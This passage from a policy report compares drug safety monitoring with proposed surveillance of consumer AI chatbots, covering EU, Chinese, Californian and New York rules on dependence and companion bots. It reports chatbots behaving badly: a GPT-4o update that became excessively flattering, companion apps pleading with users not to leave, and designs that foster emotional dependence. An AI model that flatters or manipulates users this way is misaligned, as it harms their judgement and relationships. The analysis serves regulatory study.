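If a 62-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, her doctor has little reason to suspect her painkiller, because her age, blood pressure or smoking could explain it. A doctor who sees Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels, will immediately ask what the patient has been taking, because the condition is very rare and so often caused by a drug. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore consider spontaneous reports adequate for such reactions, but recommend health records for common illnesses such as heart disease and cancer.

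The ratio has the same weakness even when doctors report everything. A drug that makes a very rare reaction 50 times as common will have a PRR of roughly 50, while a drug that doubles heart attacks will have one of about 2, which barely meets the threshold Evans and colleagues proposed. Yet the second drug does far more harm. If a million people take each drug for a year, and the rare reaction normally affects one in a million, the first drug causes 49 extra cases. At the rates in APPROVe, rofecoxib would cause about 7,200 extra events in a group that size.

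Health records include heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects a drug. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* examines how soon British records could have revealed the drug's heart risk. The researchers first compared patients who had suffered a heart attack or similar event with patients who had not. Current users of rofecoxib had an 18% higher risk than past users, and the difference became statistically significant three years after the drug's launch. The researchers then compared each patient's use around the time of the event with their own use at other times, so that lasting traits such as sex or family history could not distort the result. This time they found an 83% higher risk, which was detectable after two years.

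Regulators might therefore have had a signal in 2001 or 2002. Those dates are probably optimistic, because the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator in 2001 would have been searching many drugs for many harms, and some of the alerts would have been false. The answer also depends heavily on the method, since the 18% and 83% figures both came from the same country's records.

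Another study, *The Tell-Tale Heart*, tracked heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals from 1997 to 2006 without using information about who had taken rofecoxib. Admissions were 18.5% higher while both rofecoxib and a related drug, celecoxib, were on sale, and the excess disappeared within a month of rofecoxib's withdrawal. The timing is striking, but something else probably contributed to the increase. If the drugs roughly doubled the risk, about one in five of the people at risk would have had to be taking them to produce an excess that large, which is hard to believe. Still, this is one of the few methods that could in principle detect the effects of ambient exposure, because it compares whole populations over time instead of users with non-users.

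### What regulators can do now

In 2007, partly because of Vioxx, the US Congress told the FDA to build a system for searching health records. The system, Sentinel, is a form of *active surveillance*, in which the regulator looks for harm instead of waiting for reports. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same program, which might count strokes among new users of two drugs. They run it and return totals instead of patients' files.

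The FDA can also use Sentinel to check whether a surge in reports reflects a real increase in harm. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the US in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors had used the older alternative, warfarin, for decades and seldom reported that it caused bleeding. When the FDA checked records through Sentinel's pilot programme, bleeding did not appear more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin. A later FDA study of older patients adjusted more carefully for differences between the groups and found fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran, but more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel. The first comparison was reassuring but incomplete, because differences between the groups can confound such comparisons. Records also contain only what a clinic recorded or billed for, so they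 will usually omit a patient's loneliness.

#### Studies and reports that companies must produce

The same law let the FDA order a company to study a specific risk after approval. Before that, the agency had often relied on companies' promises to do so. European regulators can also order such studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes one, on an inhaled painkiller for emergency patients. The study aimed for 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected a few of these patients to develop liver problems whatever they took, so they added comparison groups who received other treatment.

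A regulator can also set in advance how much risk a company must rule out. In 2008 the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out, before approval, an 80% increase in the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and to rule out a 30% increase after approval. Meeting these limits required large, expensive trials. By the time the FDA withdrew the guidance in 2020, the completed trials had found no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

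Companies also send regulators *periodic benefit-risk reports*. In the EU, these are due by default every six months for a drug's first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. In each report, the company estimates how many people have taken the drug, reviews any new signals, and assesses whether the benefits still outweigh the harms. The company has an interest in concluding that they do, but it has to put its argument in writing on a fixed date, even if nothing seems wrong, and the regulator can challenge it.

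#### From warning to withdrawal

When the evidence is strong enough, a regulator usually starts with the mildest response that might work. It can add a side effect to the label, put a boxed warning at the top, or restrict who gets the drug. In the US, for example, women who could become pregnant must take pregnancy tests before they can get isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. Withdrawal comes last, and in the US the company often withdraws the drug voluntarily, as Merck did.

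In February 2005 a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that rofecoxib's benefits could justify selling it despite a doubled risk of heart attack, since some patients had found that nothing else relieved their pain. The panel had good data on the harm, but still had to judge how much pain relief would justify one extra cardiovascular event a year for every 140 patients. Merck never brought rofecoxib back. Celecoxib is still sold, with a boxed warning about heart attacks and strokes.

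### What consumer AI lacks

How well drug monitoring works depends on several conditions that regulators rarely have to think about, and consumer AI only partly meets some of them.

| Condition | Medicines | Consumer AI |
|---|---|---|
| A named product | The label identifies the drug, and its active ingredient stays the same | Partly met. People know the brand, but the provider can change the model behind it overnight |
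| A known dose | A prescription specifies an amount, such as 25 milligrams a day | Missing. Providers can count minutes and messages, but nobody has shown which measure predicts harm |
| Clinicians who report | A doctor prescribes the drug and often sees the patient again | Mostly missing. Nobody prescribes a chatbot, and a doctor may not ask about it |
| Background rates | Health records show how common most illnesses are without the drug | Partly met. Rates exist for depression and suicide, but not for worse judgement or neglected friendships |

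Identifying the product is the easiest of these problems to fix, since a provider could log which version of a model each user had. Background rates are becoming harder to collect because researchers need people who don't use AI, or records from before people started using it, and both are getting scarcer.

The most important difference between drugs and AI may be that AI users have no clinician to report harms. Drug regulators receive too few reports even though doctors know what they prescribed and have a form to fill in. Someone who has stopped checking a chatbot's answers has no reason to see a doctor about it, and even if they saw one, their medical record would probably have no place to note the chatbot. A reporting scheme for AI would need somebody else to notice the harm and connect it to the product.

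Depression would be hard to find this way even with good reporting because, like a heart attack and unlike a rare skin reaction, it has many other causes. In the earlier example, chatbots raised the yearly rate of depression among teenagers from 8% to 9.2%. If doctors reported every case with equal care, the reporting ratio would be only about 1.15. Reports would work better for detecting the delusion that a particular chatbot has become conscious, since few other things cause it and the patient will usually name the product.

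## What would post-market surveillance of general-purpose AI require?

General-purpose AI models, which people use for many different tasks, have no clinicians to report slow harm, so a surveillance system would have to look for it. Several laws already require AI companies to monitor their products after release, but mostly for disasters or breaches of other rules.

### What existing laws require

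| Duty | Who has it | What they must look for | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements | General chatbots, and changes in users |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health and other serious incidents | General chatbots, and mild harm from any system |
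| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and risks on a large scale | Most dependence and loss of skill |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks and severe incidents | Almost all slow harm |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Risks to society, including to mental well-being | Smaller services, and possibly most chatbot conversations |

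Article 72 most resembles drug monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must collect data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime. But the data concern the system's performance and its compliance with requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Software that highlights growths in the bowel could pass every check while the doctors who use it lose the ability to work without it. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish a template for monitoring plans, and it could use the template to ask for data about users as well.

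Article 73 requires a report only after an event. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement". The definition, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), covers harm to the "collective interests of individuals", but only if the company has also broken an EU law that protects those individuals. A chatbot can make people dependent without breaking any such law, so this category can miss diffuse harm.

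Article 55 does cover general chatbots, because it applies to the most capable models regardless of how they are used. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

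Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback or analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. They must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, including over many exchanges. A government using a model to swing an election would fit this description, but unplanned sycophancy fits it poorly. The code also gives risks to public mental health as an example of other risks that companies may need to consider. A company could therefore monitor dependence under the code, but it has a lot of freedom to decide that the risk is too small to require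 monitoring.

The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must report harm from such a catastrophe and injuries from a loss of control over a model, among other incidents. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027, also focus on severe events. If chatbots slightly raised the rate of depression among teenagers, no single incident would account for the extra cases, and the companies would have nothing to report.

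### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is the most promising of these laws for addressing slow harm. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include serious negative consequences for people's mental well-being. Article 35 requires providers to reduce the risks they find, if necessary by changing the design of their services.

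On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are more hopeful, because Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems" and they think the chat function could count as one. They also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network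 and not for its messaging, which is a precedent against including chat.

Whether oversight of ChatGPT's search function also covers ordinary conversations matters a great deal for slow harm. The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but someone who asks about a quarrel with her sister probably won't trigger a web search. The best argument for covering her conversation is that the same model may write both the search results and the reply to her. If training has made the model sycophantic, OpenAI can hardly assess the search results without examining that training. This argument is weaker for features that have little to do with search, such as a voice designed to sound affectionate.

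Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade board, doubts that the DSA can deal with cumulative harm even where it applies. The DSA recognises risks to society but sets no threshold at which the gradual effects of lawful content oblige a regulator to intervene. Kommerskollegium proposes no new legislation, but it wants the EU to clarify how the DSA applies to designs that influence behaviour, enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulation consistently, and give regulators more data and expertise. It argues that EU law already treats scale as a reason to regulate, as in the DSA's threshold of 45 million users.

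One case suggests that regulators can manage without a threshold. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first assessing whether it might be addictive. By August the company had agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently, although the Commission had not shown that they had harmed anybody. But a company can drop a rewards scheme more easily than a chatbot's tone, because the scheme is a separate feature.

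Kommerskollegium's comparison with chemicals also weakens its case for relying on existing law. The EU's early chemical laws dealt with particular substances and hazards, and worked badly for widespread exposure to many chemicals at once. The EU responded with REACH, a new law that replaced many of the old ones. Using the DSA now is still sensible because a new law would take years, and legislators could learn from the first risk assessments what the new law needed to add.

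### Trend reporting

The closest legal model for mild, frequent harm is Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the rise could make the device's risks unacceptable when weighed against its benefits. Manufacturers must state in advance how they will detect a rise and over what period. The authorities can then make their own assessment and order the manufacturer to act.

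Suppose a glucose sensor that sticks to the skin normally gives 2 users in 10,000 a rash each month. A manufacturer with a million users would expect about 200 rashes a month, and random variation would usually keep the count between about 172 and 228. If it receives 300 reports in a month with the same number of users, it has a trend to investigate, even if no rash was serious and nobody knows which ones its new adhesive caused. But if it now has 1.5 million users, it should expect about 300 reports.

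A chatbot provider could do the same with the share of users who score highly on a dependence questionnaire. This would avoid the main problem with the AI Act's incident reports, because the provider would not have to link any one person's troubles to the chatbot.

A regulator should fix the baseline at launch. If a company compares each quarter only with the one before, a rate that rises by 3% every quarter may never look unusual, even though it will be 60% higher after four years. The regulator should also approve the method for setting the baseline, since a company that predicts a high rate of dependence will seldom have to report a rise.

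Article 88 applies only to medical devices, which most chatbots are not, and the FDA's latest work has the same limit. On August 18, 2026, the agency requested comments by October 19 on a discussion paper about regulating medical devices that use generative AI. According to a summary by the insurer Medmarc, *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, FDA staff think it may be impractical to evaluate every input before sale, so they may have to require more evidence afterwards. The amount would depend on how autonomous the device is and how serious the consequences of a malfunction would be. Companies might have to repeat benchmark tests and check whether performance gets worse, and hospitals and insurers could share the work.

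This is a notable concession from an agency that relies heavily on testing before sale. However, most of these checks examine the software's answers, so they could detect that a therapy chatbot had started giving worse advice, but not that its patients had stopped talking to anyone else.

### Who reports, and who acts

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues designed a reporting system for all kinds of AI after surveying 11 American reporting systems in fields from vaccines to aviation. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. Users and businesses could report milder ones voluntarily. Regulators would keep the mandatory list narrow at first, because too many trivial reports can hide the important ones, and would review it regularly as they learned more.

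Staff could sort reports much as the FDA does, by how severe the event was, whether anyone had seen it before, and whether the product probably caused it. They would then send each report to an agency that already handles the subject. For example, the FDA would get reports of medical AI failures, and the aviation reporting system would get reports of AI failures in aircraft. A central AI office might coordinate the agencies and flag reports that concerned more than one of them.

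Gailmard and colleagues also consider how to get people to report. Pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can avoid having their licences suspended. A similar protection might encourage an engineer to report that an update had made a chatbot more manipulative.

The design is sensible for accidents, but it relies almost entirely on volunteers to report slow harm, and the woman who stopped checking her chatbot's answers has not noticed anything to report. It is also unclear which agency would receive a report about her. The Federal Trade Commission could investigate if a company had deceived her, but no American agency is responsible for a gradual loss of judgement.

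In an older proposal, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) asked governments to collect more than reports and to link three kinds of information: where businesses have built AI into their products, how people use those products, and what happens to people as a result. Governments could start by asking companies for figures such as the number of users, the amount of use in each region and industry, and the share of requests that concern therapy or medicine.

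Governments have since adopted parts of this proposal. The EU's code of practice introduced monitoring after release, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended better responses to AI incidents, mainly in cybersecurity. The Commission designated ChatGPT based on its number of users, one of the figures Stein and colleagues had suggested collecting. None of these measures links people's use of AI to their later health or skills, which was the main point of the proposal.

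### A system that could detect slow harm

A surveillance system would first need a public register of model versions, so that researchers can tell which product people were using. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that a company can make an AI system more capable without a new model, by giving it new tools or letting it do more computation for each answer. A company can also change the system's effect on users without a new model, for example by switching on memory or telling the model to be friendlier. The register should therefore record changes to memory, tools, notifications and standing instructions as well as the model's name, with the date of each change and the share of users who received it. Companies could leave out details that would help attackers.

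Providers would also publish monthly exposure figures. These would show how many people use each version, by age group and broad purpose, and how many use it for hours a day, since an average would hide these heavy users.

Most of the evidence on harm would come from standing panels. An independent body would recruit a large sample of users and non-users and ask them a few questions every three months about dependence, loneliness and whether they check what AI tells them. Some would take short skill tests, and some would agree to share their usage records. A panel could find changes that its members haven't noticed. The woman with the chatbot can't say when she stopped checking its answers, but if a panel had asked her in March, June and September whether she had checked its last answer, her replies would show roughly when she stopped. Including non-users would help detect ambient exposure.

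Outside researchers also need access to company data, and the DSA gives them two routes. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) lets other researchers, including those at nonprofits, use data publicly accessible on the service. That works for social media posts but gives little access to chatbots, because conversations are private. Researchers who follow the rules should also have legal protection, so that a company can't sue them or close their accounts over results it dislikes.

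Finally, each large provider would submit periodic reports, as drug companies do. Each report would present the panel's results alongside the provider's own data. When the other evidence is unclear, regulators could order the provider to pay for an independent study.

### From a signal to a correction

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company's tests before launch had looked good, partly because users who tried the new version tended to like it. People noticed the flattery because it was so obvious, and they posted examples online. A surveillance system has to catch updates that change people's habits without producing obvious examples for them to post.

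Suppose a provider releases an update in March to a random half of its users and keeps the rest on the old version until the autumn. An independent panel includes 28,000 of these users, and half of them fill in a questionnaire in May. Of the 7,000 respondents with the old version, 280 (4%) score above the cut-off for high dependence, compared with 350 (5%) of the 7,000 with the new version. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. If the service has 50 million users, having all of them on the new version instead of the old one would make about 500,000 more of them highly dependent.

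The panel's staff first look for ordinary explanations, such as more people dropping out of one group than the other. In June they question the remaining 14,000 members and find a similar gap. The register shows that the update added an instruction for the model to end most replies with a question, and usage records show that evening conversations have become longer.

The regulator now pauses the rollout and gives the provider 15 days to respond. The provider replies that people talk longer because they enjoy the new version more. This may be true, so the regulator orders a trial that randomly assigns people to the old version, the new one, or the new one without the closing questions. If dependence falls back to about 4% in the group without the questions, the provider removes them for everyone and records the change in the register. The panel checks again in the winter.

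The evidence in this example would justify removing the chatbot's closing questions, because users would lose very little. It would be much too weak to justify taking the chatbot off the market, as a high dependence score is not an illness. The result would remain useful after the provider replaced the model, since the regulator could check whether the new one also asked closing questions.

Staggered updates have a cost of their own, because half the users have to wait for improvements. Urgent safety fixes would need an exemption.

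### Noise, cost and open models

A system that measures so much will raise false alarms. If panels compare two versions of 20 services four times a year on five measures, they make 400 comparisons a year. At the usual 5% significance level, about 10 of these will wrongly indicate harm. Requiring a second group of panel members to confirm each result, as in the example, would cut this to about one every four years. But the panels would then miss about a third of real rises as large as the one in the example.

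Small firms can't afford to run surveys, but exempting them completely would be a mistake. A companion app with 300,000 users who each spend 90 minutes a day on it is used for as many hours as a general chatbot with 5.4 million users who each spend five minutes, yet the app would fall far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. A small firm could register its updates and report its usage figures, most of which it probably collects anyway. The regulator's panel would handle the surveys, pooling similar apps where one had too few users to study alone.

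*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, are harder to monitor. Stein and colleagues note that a cloud company often hosts these models and handles the usage data, but people can also run them on their own computers, where nobody collects that data. Panels partly solve this problem because they survey people rather than rely on company logs. A firm that builds a companion app on an open model can have the same duties as any other provider. Regulators would have no practical way to correct a model that someone had already downloaded.

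The most serious obstacle may be regulators' limited capacity. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion. Three of the same researchers argue in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) that a reporting system could start small and grow without a large new agency. Panels would cost more. At $10 per questionnaire, surveying 28,000 users of each of 20 services four times a year would cost $22.4 million.

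AI companies could pay for this, but the EU would need to change how it charges them. The DSA lets the Commission recover its costs from the companies it supervises, up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income, so a company that is losing money pays nothing, however many users it has. Regulators could charge by the number of users instead. If the 20 services had 500 million users between them, the panels would cost less than five cents per user a year.

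## Can duties triggered by how people use AI prevent harm?

Surveillance detects harm only after some users have suffered it. A usage-pattern duty is meant to make a company act sooner, while someone is still using its product in a risky way. China, New York and California have adopted such duties since 2025, mainly for companion chatbots.

A duty can start after a set time, such as two hours of continuous use, or when a user shows signs of dependence. It can also apply to design features that encourage heavy use, such as a chatbot acting hurt when someone tries to leave, even if no one has yet used the product too much.

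| Law | Trigger | What the company must do | Users covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | Three hours of use | Repeat the notice that the companion is not human | All ages | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Three hours of use | Remind the user to take a break | Users the company knows are under 18 | Injured users can sue |
| China's Interim Measures (July 2026) | Two hours of use; signs of dependence; design that induces dependence | Remind the user of the time; show pop-ups; avoid the banned design | All ages, with extra rules for minors | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or suspension of the service |
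| California, SB 1119 (most duties from July 2027) | One hour per session or two hours a day; listed features | End the session; take reasonable measures against the features | Under-18s, and everyone if the company doesn't check ages | Up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children can also sue |
| New York, S9051B (from January 2027) | Twelve listed features | Remove the features | Everyone the company has not found to be an adult | Up to $25,000 per violation |

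Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 1, 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine start in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation and against rewards for using the chatbot more.

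### Reminders and time limits

China's rules require companies to remind everyone who uses a covered service to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the steps a company must take when a user seems dependent. But in the full text, available in Japanese as シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 18 covers dependence and the reminder in separate sentences. If a company notices that a user is becoming excessively dependent, it must show pop-ups saying that an AI is writing the replies. The sentence requiring the two-hour reminder doesn't mention dependence. The draft also listed the two triggers as alternatives, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025).

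New York's 2025 law also covers users of all ages. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* compares it with California's SB 243. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Sidley, SB 243 requires a break reminder only for users the company knows are minors.

California has already decided to drop that reminder. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that it repeals SB 243's rules for minors and replaces them with much more detailed ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1, so California seems to require no break reminders for the six months in between.

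From July, the chatbot must stop rather than just suggest a break. The text of SB 1119, published by CalMatters (2026), limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. The chatbot also can't send them push notifications or remember earlier conversations, though the memory rule has some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

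#### Why hours are a poor trigger

A two-hour trigger misses people who become dependent in shorter sessions. In the British trial of warmer chatbots, people became attached through sessions of five to ten minutes. The woman who stopped checking her chatbot's answers may never have used it for two hours at a stretch. The trigger would also send an unnecessary reminder to a novelist who spends an afternoon working out a plot with a companion app.

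Rules about continuous use also miss people who return often. Someone who has twelve 20-minute conversations in a day has talked for four hours without triggering a reminder. California's daily limit would cover this case, but it counts only time spent on chatbots that one company controls. If a teenager spent two hours on each of three companies' apps, that time would not be added together.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, Ambrose (2026) advises legislators not to regulate time limits. Ambrose wants companies to offer limits that parents can set, because families differ. California's rule also lets parents raise or lower its limits. The two approaches differ mainly for children whose parents never open the settings, who would have no limit under Ambrose's plan and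 a two-hour limit under California's. Only a default limit will reach these children, though no study has shown that two hours is the right number.

#### Do reminders and limits work?

No published trial seems to have tested break reminders on chatbots. The closest evidence comes from online gambling. In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-up messages that a gambling website showed to people who had played 1,000 slot games in a row. Of those shown a plain message, 0.67% stopped playing, compared with 1.39% of those shown a message that also told them how few people play for so long. The second message doubled the share who stopped, but nearly everyone kept playing. Chatbot users may be easier to interrupt than people deep in a gambling session, and a company could test this cheaply by randomly varying the wording and timing of its reminders.

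Strict limits have a mixed record too. In late 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and reported in 2023 that they found no evidence of a fall in heavy gaming. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before, an increase the team considered too small to matter. The data did not include players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors. But some minors probably borrowed adults' accounts, as they could with a chatbot. China also enforced its limit with real-name registration, which no American state requires for chatbots.

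### Signs of dependence

A trigger based on dependence would avoid interrupting the novelist and might catch someone who becomes attached while using AI for ten minutes a day. But it requires the company to recognise dependence, and China's Measures don't define the signs of dependence.

Even good software for detecting dependence would wrongly flag many users. Suppose that 2% of a service's million users are dependent on it, and that the software flags 80% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would flag 16,000 dependent users and 49,000 others, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. These mistakes would hardly matter if the company responded with a pop-up, but they would matter a great deal if it locked people out or called their families.

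China chose the pop-up, which is easy to justify but may achieve little. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun expect people to be much less likely to become emotionally dependent if they clearly know they are talking to a machine (段, 王 and colleagues, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 2026). But participants in the British trial knew they were talking to an AI and became attached anyway. A message suggesting that the user call a friend would at least address the problem. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), thinks services should encourage this, but Article 18 doesn't require it.

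The duty also begins only when a company notices the signs, which could give companies a reason not to look for them. The Measures reduce this problem by requiring every provider to be able to warn users about excessive dependence. Providers must also assess the safety of their services and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The 100,000-user threshold would cover many small companion apps that the EU's Digital Services Act misses. The assessment must cover how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages, but its list of required contents does not mention how many users are dependent.

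#### What gambling regulation adds

Online gambling firms in Britain have a stronger version of this duty. Since September 2022, rules have required them to watch every customer for indicators of harm, such as spending, time spent gambling and changes in behaviour. If the indicators are strong, the firm's software must act automatically, and the firm must stop sending the customer marketing and new bonus offers. It must also check whether its interventions work.

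In March 2023 the Gambling Commission announced that companies in the William Hill group would pay £19.2 million for failing to meet earlier versions of its rules. One new customer had spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. The largest fine under China's Measures is only about $30,000, and it applies only if the violation harms someone's life or health. Chinese regulators can also order a service to stop, which is a more serious threat than the fine.

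It is hard to say how much harm the British duty has prevented, because it applied to all licensed online firms at once and left no comparison group. The case does show that companies can monitor individual customers on a large scale, but gambling firms can spot harm more easily than chatbot companies can. Losing £23,000 in 20 minutes is an obvious warning sign and may be a harm in itself. A chatbot company sees only messages and time spent, and has to guess how they affect the rest of the user's life.

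Both industries have the same conflict of interest, because the customers who show signs of harm are often among the most profitable. The British rules let each firm define what counts as a strong indicator. If AI law did the same, a company could set the threshold so high that it rarely had to act. A regulator could prevent this by limiting how high the threshold can be, or by testing the company's software on a sample of users who also fill in an independent questionnaire.

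### Features that encourage dependence

The best experimental evidence is about chatbot design. Most of the randomised trials varied how a chatbot behaved, such as how warm or flattering it was, and none tested a daily time limit. A rule about design can also protect users starting with their first conversation, without anyone needing to identify which users are dependent.

China's Measures forbid providers to flatter users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. The wording seems to describe a single sequence in which each step leads to the next, so a regulator may have to prove all of them, including the damage. Another article forbids providers to make addiction or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service. This rule is easier to apply because it concerns the provider's aims, and a regulator could look for evidence of those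 in the company's internal targets. But a company whose product makes people dependent by accident would not break it.

Article 19 of the Measures is the simplest of these provisions. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop and may not prolong the conversation. This would end the pleas to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps making when users said goodbye. A regulator could check for such pleas in minutes, and no user would lose anything of value.

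Xinhua reported on the day the Measures took effect that three of China's largest AI services, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently suspended their AI agent features. It did not give the companies' reasons, but the timing suggests that they thought withdrawing the features was safer than trying to make them comply. Some users may have lost a companion as a result, much as Replika's users did in 2023.

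#### Reasonable measures or no lapses

California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B ban many of the same chatbot features for minors. Both prohibit chatbots from flattering a child excessively or claiming to have feelings. SB 1119 also prohibits them from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support, and asking for money to keep the relationship going.

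The states differ in what they expect of companies. California's rules let a company show that it tried to prevent the behaviour. They require companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent it and to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Independent audits start in 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

New York's S9051B, formally *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), makes it unlawful to provide a minor with a feature that does any of twelve things "at any point" during an interaction. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, is concerned that one unexpected reply might make a company liable. Suppose a chatbot sends New York's minors a million replies a day and flatters them in one out of a thousand.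 If a court counted each flattering reply as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million a day. Because the statute bans features rather than individual replies, a court might instead treat the design as the violation, but the statute doesn't settle the question.

One of New York's twelve features is memory. A chatbot may not use anything personal that a minor told it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This makes it harder for the chatbot to seem like a friend who knows the child, an impression that probably encourages attachment. But the Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier mention of the allergy to warn the child. California avoids the most serious cases by exempting information needed for a child's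 safety.

New York's provision on engagement is weak because it bans replies that "optimize user engagement" only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. A chatbot that ended every reply with a question to keep a teenager talking might not violate it.

The law covers general assistants as well as companions, because it applies to any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation. Tools for research or technical help are exempt only if they can't discuss other subjects, so ChatGPT is covered even when a student uses it for chemistry. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council of New York State objects that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. This seems exaggerated, since a company could offer minors a version without the twelve features. But no company can guarantee that a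 language model will never flatter anyone, so some may decide it is safer to exclude minors. Legislators had already removed the most impractical provision. The January draft published by the New York State Senate would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". That draft would also have let injured users sue, a right the final law leaves out.

### Adults, age checks and free speech

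*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares Chinese and American policy. It describes the American approach as letting adults decide how close they get to an AI, with the law intervening only in emergencies such as suicide. China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people. The contrast is fair for adults, but SB 1119 and S9051B have since moved American law closer to China's for minors.

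A reminder every two hours barely restricts an adult's freedom, and a rule that makes it easy to leave increases it. A ban on flattery or warmth for adults would be harder to defend. Ibrahim and colleagues found that many people prefer a flattering chatbot, and an adult may reasonably want a kind companion. The case for protecting adults is strongest when a feature hinders something they are trying to do, such as log off.

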